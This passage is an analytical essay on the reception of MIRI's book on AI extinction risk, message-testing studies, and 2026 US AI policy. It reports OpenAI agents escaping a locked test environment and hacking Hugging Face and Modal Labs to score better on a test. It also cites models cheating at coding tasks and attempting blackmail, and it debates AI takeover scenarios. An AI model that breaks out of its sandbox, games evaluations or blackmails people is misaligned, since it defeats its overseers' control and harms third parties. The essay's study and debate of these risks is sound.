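Soares thought the reaction to advance copies was better evidence, and he reported the refusals as well as the praise. Famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey mostly did not answer. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. But he believed that he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were changing their view of the Overton window, but cautioned that courage working in 2025 did not show it would have worked in 2023.

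Not all the endorsers accepted the book's thesis. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the president on national security, came close, calling the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former homeland security official, wrote that the issue demanded attention, which someone could believe while thinking extinction quite unlikely. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. The endorsements show that experienced officials were willing to endorse a book with this title, but not how many readers changed their minds.

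The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. The blogger Zvi, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported early on that it had reached number eight in Apple's nonfiction chart and number two in Britain, with average ratings of 4.8 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads. Sales are a poor measure of persuasion, especially here, because the book's authors had asked people who already shared their fears to preorder it so that it would reach the bestseller lists. MIRI also spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

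Reviewers disagreed about how good the book was. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a potential wake-up call that was "such a chore to read", and The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed it as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and weak analysis. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research enjoyed the writing and hoped more people would read the book. His review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), rejected its thesis and recommendations but called its first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience.

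At the end of 2025, MIRI wrote that it seemed early "to confidently assess the book's impact", though it saw promising signs. Millions of people had watched interviews with the authors, journalists covering AI companies routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and several members of Congress had told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action.

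Others saw less effect from the book. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a March 2026 interview with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, opens by observing that most people had "moved on" from the subject. Shlegeris later said, without much confidence, that the book had done less to change public opinion than *AI 2027*, an online scenario about the near future of AI. Someone who liked the book better agreed that its visible effect had been smaller so far, but expected continued sales and university courses to increase that effect.

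### Does softer wording show a lack of courage?

Yudkowsky has contrasted his own message with a typical effective altruist message that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence will kill everyone, but the chance is worryingly high. He suspected that people chose this wording largely because of what one can say "in polite company". Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser denied this and said the difference was mainly about how confident anyone can be about such technology.

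Soares's definition of courage answers part of this objection, because it doesn't require certainty. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone can say so plainly, as Muehlhauser did when he described the conclusion of his own reasoning, and so can people who think the chance is 10%. But the definition doesn't help an outsider tell whether someone who says 10% is being sincere or timid, so Yudkowsky would need evidence about people's motives as well as their wording.

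### A stronger claim than the policy needs

Will MacAskill raised a different objection in a short Twitter review that had more than 100,000 views. He wrote that the book's proposal was extremely unlikely to happen, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted from more concrete work. Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, understood him to be asking governments to sit back while companies raced. MacAskill replied that this was not his view.

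He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1% and 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1–10%. He favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, pursuing many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical stage. If the book had argued for that, he said, he might have disputed some arguments without worrying about what readers would conclude. He feared that the book would instead lead some people to neglect the easier measures, accept a dangerous centralisation of power, or decide that they were doomed because a decades-long ban would never happen.

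As an example of this harm, MacAskill said that the year before he had tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person took the danger seriously but equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that this was largely because of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. This is one conversation and a guess about its cause, and Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million only months after the book came out. Still, it is a rare concrete case in which bluntness may have lost the field funding.

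Shlegeris found the same problem in the book's reasoning. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* often drops those conditions, and its argument then depends on the further assumption that whatever changes before superintelligence arrives won't affect the outcome. Shlegeris thinks the changes could matter a great deal, because by then researchers will have worked with much stronger AI, watched it do harmful things nobody intended, and perhaps used it to help with alignment. He would have been "entirely on board" with a weaker thesis, that nobody knows whether humanity will survive and that developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction.

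One reader of his review replied that alignment was still alchemy, and that relying on AI assistance would mean getting from there to a successful first Moon landing in about three years. The reader thought people who heard of such a plan should be very worried. Another reader said they had never heard a realistic account of things going well without an agreement to delay building superintelligence for quite a while.

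Bensinger did not try to prove the stronger claim to Shlegeris. He said that if critics agreed with MIRI about most of what mattered for policy, they were free to attack the rest, but they should also state the agreement loudly. He listed the points he thought they shared:

- The situation is crazy and the companies are wildly irresponsible.
- Governments should become closely involved and monitor computing power extensively.
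- The world might at some point want a slowdown or a halt.

He would have felt "dramatically more positive" about MacAskill's review if it had included one extra sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. MacAskill was happy to say so, and partly accepted the criticism that his review had lacked alarm. Shlegeris still thought it fair for reviewers to answer the claim the authors had chosen to emphasise.

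MacAskill only partly agrees with MIRI. He wants the option to slow down later, but he leaned slightly towards thinking that faster progress now was good, because he thought it would make society notice the problem sooner and bring on the most dangerous stage while computing power was still scarce. He said he often changed his mind about this.

Whether a halt is justified depends on how much of the risk easier measures could remove, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If easier measures can reduce it to 2%, a halt can remove at most 2 more percentage points, and its harms might outweigh that benefit. If they only reduce it to 18%, a halt could remove up to 18. So *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can make the case for a halt without showing that everyone will certainly die, but it does need to show that the easier measures won't work, and this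 is the claim MacAskill and Shlegeris doubt most. Another participant in the discussion sided with MIRI on this point, arguing that those measures would not bring the risk below 50%.

### Objections to the argument itself

Collier also worries about superintelligence, but she thought the book's case for certain doom was missing a step. The book says humanity gets only one try, and she replied that this is true only if the first dangerous AI is so different from earlier systems that nothing learned from them applies. A fast leap in ability would explain that difference, but the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

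She also found the book "selectively permeable to evidence". One reason it gives for expecting AI to have alien values is that engineers grow AI, yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. The book describes how Microsoft's chatbot "Sydney" turned hostile in 2023 but does not mention that companies had since made such behaviour rare.

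*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response on LessWrong, defends the book's claim that humanity gets only one try, without assuming a sudden leap in AI capability. It argues that people may learn something from a weak AI that attempts a takeover and fails, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier answered that things other than intelligence, such as slow biological experiments, might limit an AI's ability to take over the world, so there could be a wide range of systems that outperform experts but cannot defeat humanity.

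She conceded that she had made the book's position sound more extreme than it is, and a commenter showed that some of what she called new in Sable had precedents that the book itself mentions. But she kept her main objection, asking why the lessons of earlier models would be useless if Sable only does more of what they did. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

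Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, are much less worried. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They complained that the book's chapter on misalignment relies on fiction, including a dialogue between two aliens, and offers almost no research on real systems. The book's supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, such as models cheating at coding tasks, attempting blackmail or praising Hitler. Barnett and his co-founders objected that people do all of these things.

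They also rejected the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they compared training to a child's upbringing instead. Someone raised where everybody thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

The critics thought no test could disprove the book's theory, because the book dismisses friendly behaviour by AI as role-play. By that reasoning, they wrote, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They also expected AI to go through a long stage in which it could sometimes resist control but could not take over, giving people time to find and fix problems.

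One reply is that a powerful system with ordinary human selfishness could be as dangerous as an alien one, so showing that bad behaviour is humanlike is not very comforting. Bensinger restated the argument without appealing to evolution. He argued that training tends to produce many conflicting drives that happen to balance out as good performance, that today's models show signs of this, and that companies patch the symptoms without understanding the cause. He did not think polite chatbots were much evidence about superintelligence.

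The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of each position. It counts against the view that harmful behaviour by AI would stay minor. But people discovered it, survived it and could study it, as Barnett and his co-founders would expect at an intermediate stage. It cannot show whether the lessons people learn from such incidents will still apply to a superintelligence.

### What message tests have measured

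Whether the argument is sound and whether it persuades people are separate questions. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of extinction risk, tested Yudkowsky's *TIME* article in April 2023. It recruited 350 American adults online, gave each of seven groups of 50 one article or video about AI, and questioned them before and after. It asked which events might cause human extinction, how likely extinction was, and how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 10. Six of the items produced these approximate changes:

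| Item | Share whose awareness of AI as a threat rose | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk (points) | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on AI going rogue | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
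| Fox News article | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

The seventh item, another *TIME* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised the mean estimate by about 4 points. Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide shutdown therefore did about as well as calls for a six-month pause. But 52% of a group of 50 is only two people more than 48%, and with groups this small each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points. The items also differed in author, outlet and length, and the Observatory thought trust in the outlet explained much of the variation. No group read something unrelated, so some of the increase may have come from asking the same questions twice. The results are decent evidence that blunt writing did not immediately repel readers, but they only weakly support the claim that it works better than gentler writing.

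An earlier round of testing had similar results. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups and found that awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item. It did not check how long the effect lasted.

The test closest to the book took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from broad ranges, so it moved up by only one range.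 The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, but the result fits the reception of the book, which Shlegeris recommended to ordinary readers while rejecting its thesis.

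Soares measured the effect of his own talk, and he and Kestin listed many of the study's weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nobody heard a milder talk for comparison, so the study shows only that a frank presentation can shift an interested audience's views slightly, at least for an evening.

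In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared themes by testing messages on 1,063 people, and their results count against MIRI's approach. They found that extinction was the theme least likely to mobilise people in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They suggested that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They thought "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might catch people's attention but then provoke them to dismiss it.

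This is the best available evidence against leading with extinction, but it does not settle what MIRI should do. Trippenbach and his colleagues wanted to find out what gets people to act, and expected pressure over everyday harms to make governments more willing to reduce AI risks in general. But MIRI needs people to demand a halt. A parent angry about chatbots might be satisfied by age limits, which would do nothing about superintelligence. To compare the approaches, researchers would have to randomly assign people to blunt or mild messages from the same speaker, then ask some weeks later whether they supported a halt and had done anything about it.

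Campaigners may be able to talk about both present harms and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages about AI. The most effective story, which appealed to both political sides, began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face breach, and finished with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, participants weren't randomly assigned to messages, and the story supported "safety guardrails", a much milder demand than a halt. Still, the findings suggest that listeners will accept talk of catastrophe if it follows something familiar. Soares objects to replacing the main danger with other issues, but this approach still includes that danger.

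Polls show that many people are concerned about AI but don't consider it a very pressing problem. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI, similar to earlier polls. When asked to name important problems without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

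The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked a narrower measure, the share of Americans who name AI unprompted when asked for three events that could cause human extinction within a century. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that this share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. With 300 people per survey, chance would not easily explain the last rise. The Observatory warned that its method was rough and that some participants did not take the questions seriously, so the trend is more informative than any single figure.

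Awareness rose by nine points in the twenty months between the surveys of April 2024 and December 2025, the period in which the book came out. It then rose by ten points in less than a year. The Observatory attributed that second increase to rapid progress in AI and to the summer's heavily reported incidents with rogue AI. The book may have helped people make sense of that news, but the surveys included no question about whether respondents had read it.

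## Public warning or work behind the scenes: which moved policy?

Public awareness of extinction risk was still rising in 2026, but a government can go years without acting on a public fear. MIRI disagrees with Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser about what gets officials to act.

Muehlhauser wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly out of public view. His examples were the government institutes that test AI models, the then-draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, the AI companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and the machines that make them. He acknowledged that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people, and that public argument might be necessary. But he thought public argument could achieve only a limited amount while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated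 little of the economy, and AI failures had caused few deaths.

MIRI agrees that political will is missing, but expects ordinary bargaining to ruin any safety law unless officials understand the danger themselves. It also meets with officials privately. In December 2025 it told supporters that it was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington, and that Malo Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons (MIRI, 2025). The two sides differ mainly over what to tell officials and how much public pressure is needed to support it.

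### Two examples from Muehlhauser's list

Company safety policies began with a small group of specialists. ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models, worked out the basic idea, in which a company names dangerous abilities in advance and promises stricter precautions for any model that has them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish their own. MIRI reported that these would include thresholds beyond which a risk would be "deemed intolerable".

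Each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, and Rob Bensinger has accused Anthropic of abandoning core commitments in this way. California has since given the practice some legal force. Its senate first passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards if the models took at least 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. After the governor vetoed it, the state passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework but lets them write it themselves.

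Muehlhauser could argue that a voluntary practice invented by a few specialists became a legal duty in about two years. MIRI could reply that lawmakers dropped the compulsory tests along the way, the kind of compromise it predicted.

The government institutes have a more public origin than his description suggests. In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging people to slow the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which became the first AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Much of the institutes' work since then has been technical and quiet, but Hogarth's blunt public warning evidently did not disqualify him, and may have helped him get the job.

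Britain set up its institute without legal power to demand models from companies, and the American arrangement is also voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version, which *Politico* counted as a victory for the industry. The White House then declined to publish its framework for AI oversight. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners objected that Congress was trying to write rules for frontier AI without being able to read the administration's plan.

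Officials had some power in practice. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June and had lifted the restrictions by early July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the administration's new role as a gatekeeper to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. If that account is right, a company's disclosure about its own product did more to get the government involved than public campaigning or behind-the-scenes advice.

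Public alarm about AI contributed less to export controls than to anything else on Muehlhauser's list. The US government imposed its main controls on advanced chips in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, and they were legally binding from the start. But their purpose was to deny China a military advantage. Officials who see AI as a contest with China may support the controls and oppose any slowdown at home for the same reason.

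### What had happened before Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that spread much further than any before it. People tend to group his resignation with the calls for a slowdown and the legislation of that autumn, but much of this came first:

- **4 June:** Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Scientific American pointed out that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliged them to.
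- **June:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan already had a federal AI bill. The headline of Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* gives that publication's opinion of its quality and its prospects.
- **9 July:** The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Vice President JD Vance had read its earlier essay, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
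- **21 July:** OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. It paused some of its own training.
- **28 July:** Staff at the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development.
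- **4 September:** The New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. It was meant to add to government action, which might come too slowly.
- **6 September:** Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

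*Pacing the Frontier* was a public letter signed by insiders, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the argument about strategy. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories, along with Meta's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, and Pachocki. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. The signatories wrote that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

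akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list of signatories as it stood on the first day, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Almost a quarter of the signatories were therefore unwilling to be named, even though their own chief executives or chief scientists had signed. The total later reached 1,224. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years, and wrote that its impact and the level of support for it had made him more hopeful about humanity's survival.

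### The resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) set out Coxon's argument more fully in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

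Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to work at MIRI, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The probability was his own estimate, and others at the company may put it much lower. His statement about the missing plan is harder to dismiss, because making such a plan is close to his job.

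Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite rules that would protect them from competitors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) answers that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private for months. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation.

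The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that if Anthropic was honest about the danger, the danger should appear in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A leaked prospectus later that month warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies must disclose serious risks to investors anyway, so the warning doesn't prove that Coxon changed the document.

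### What followed in Washington

The first official response came on the day Coxon resigned, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. Six days later, Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that President Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress.

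Congress was more receptive. In the week of the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Bills take time to write, so they had probably begun before Coxon's post. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the strongest claim that he influenced legislators. It credits his letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. Its subheading says that the resignation "reignited" a bipartisan push, which implies that others had started the effort. Without statements from the senators about why they joined, one newspaper's account is weak evidence that his letter was the reason.

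On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its vague reference to future laws leaves room for stricter rules. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

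Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. His report doesn't mention Coxon. The accord came three weeks after the resignation, and the wider alarm may have made a public ceremony more attractive to the White House, but the accord's link to the safety failures is better documented. Early in December Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, which made their promises more specific but did not yet fulfill them.

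By then Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, which had one Republican backer, comes closest to what the employees asked for in July because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

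These proposals are much stronger than the June order, and they followed the alarm. They also followed the Hugging Face breach, the employees' statement and a midterm election that, according to a November headline from the Center for AI Safety, favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Trahan, who sponsors one of the three, had been working on AI legislation since at least June. Coxon may have encouraged some of the sponsors, but the dates would look much the same if he had stayed at Anthropic and the summer's incidents had persuaded them.

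Companies also work behind the scenes. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York assemblymember Alex Bores complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Quiet persuasion may well have produced the measures Muehlhauser lists, but the industry can afford far more of it than safety advocates can. Advocates with voters' support are better placed to win private arguments against company lobbyists.

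### Why this warning spread and earlier ones did not

Coxon's case seems to support Muehlhauser's 2021 advice that people worried about AI should gain experience inside governments and companies. An outsider could not have written Coxon's letter, and Hubinger's agreement mattered because he still held his post.

But people had resigned from AI companies with public warnings before. Fortune (2026) compared how many views their posts drew. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's post had passed 115 million by the day after he published it. Views are a poor measure of persuasion, and X may have promoted the posts differently. But Sharma and Coxon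 left the same company seven months apart, so being an insider doesn't explain why Coxon's post drew more than a hundred times as many views.

Coxon's case also does not show that deliberately placing people in companies worked. He was building models when he decided to leave, and there is no sign that a funder or safety group had put him there to influence policy. In the same post, according to Fortune (2026), he asked other researchers to reconsider whether to continue the work. If many of them also left, the companies would lose the people the insider strategy relies on.

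MIRI's supporters can point out that he and Hubinger spoke bluntly about human deaths, in ordinary words, and that the message spread. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that some of the most extreme views of the risk, which give mass extinction a moderate probability, were the ones that reached the public. This is some evidence against the warning that talk of extinction would only make audiences laugh.

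Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky had said more alarming things for years, to a far smaller audience. The three resignation letters are a slightly better comparison because insiders wrote all three. Leike complained mainly about his company's priorities, while Coxon described a threat to everybody's life. Sharma's phrase was alarming but vague. Plain wording may explain part of the difference, but with only one letter of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the date.

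The timing favours a third explanation, that recent events had made the public more receptive to warnings. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which smouldered within a small community and went out. By September conditions had changed. OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five days before Coxon resigned, and Pachocki's essay came out on the Sunday in between. On the day of the resignation, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. People who had ignored AI were already wondering whether they should pay attention.

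The Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also credited the surge of attention to both the letter and the company heads who called for a slowdown in the following days.

This explanation is consistent with Muehlhauser's argument that public warnings could do only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had changed so little. By September 2026 there was an incident that anybody could understand and a mathematical proof that experts had failed to find for generations, and public warnings did much more. The explanation gives less support to his list of achievements, because the institutes and company policies had not prevented the incidents that caused the alarm, and the federal government still relied on voluntary access when it came.

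MIRI can accept most of this too, since Bourgon had wanted proposals ready in case a survivable disaster changed officials' minds. Most people who heard that software agents had broken into a company would probably have thought of ordinary cybercrime, so somebody had to explain why researchers saw it as a step towards losing control of AI. Campaigners and insiders had both been making that case for years, so the response in September may owe something to them even if the incidents determined its timing.

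### Backlash

Advocates of restraint had warned that public campaigning would create organised enemies, and it did within weeks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, described a wave of attacks on former employees and safety organisations in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He reported that the attackers portrayed AI safety as a paid influence campaign serving left-wing politics or the interests of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several politicians and the White House had been listening.

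Johnston argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of this. His account of who was behind it warrants some caution, because he is one of the campaigners under attack and relied partly on signs that newspaper articles "may have been planted". He conceded that many well-funded groups were trying to spread warnings about AI and deserved scrutiny.

If he is right about the industry's role, the backlash is a weaker argument for having kept quiet, because companies would fight a bill however discreetly its supporters had drafted it. It is also easier to accuse people of running a hidden influence campaign when they have concealed something. Oliver Habryka had worried about this in 2023, and the attackers were now tracing the funding between AI safety organisations.

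### What the participants made of it

In an update headed "Meeting the moment", MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It cited as background Coxon's resignation, the calls from company heads and employees, and the series of rogue AI incidents. MIRI did not include its own book or advertising in that list, or present the autumn as a victory for its campaign. It also continued to write for officials as well as the public. One memo, which it updated on 13 October, collects statements since 2017 in which the Chinese government signalled that it was willing to engage on global AI governance. The memo is relevant to Bessent's objection, though a government that is willing to talk can still refuse to pause.

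Opinions about the earlier silence depend on why people had been silent. One blogger who covers AI every week thought a "preference cascade" had already begun before September, and that Coxon greatly accelerated it. In a preference cascade, many people hide a view because they think few others share it, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. If so, people had stayed silent partly because others did, and more people speaking up in 2022 or 2024 might have ended the silence sooner. The anonymous signatures of July suggest that some people were still hiding their views. On Lambert's account, by contrast, earlier warnings failed because the public was not yet ready to care, and more warnings would have failed too.

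Defenders of the old priorities have not changed their minds. Amodei still held in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving took Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face breach as a sign that the early AI grants had proved worthwhile. His point about having experts ready is fair, but it does not address whether Congress should also have had a bill ready.

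Muehlhauser and Bourgon had both expected a period when officials would suddenly want advice, but they had argued for different ways of preparing for it. Thomas Larsen prepared in public, first as the founding head of the Center for AI Policy and later as a co-author of *AI 2027* and the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The center closed in 2025. But eighteen months later, all three major proposals in Congress included the government power to block a dangerous AI system that the center had wanted, though none included MIRI's international halt.
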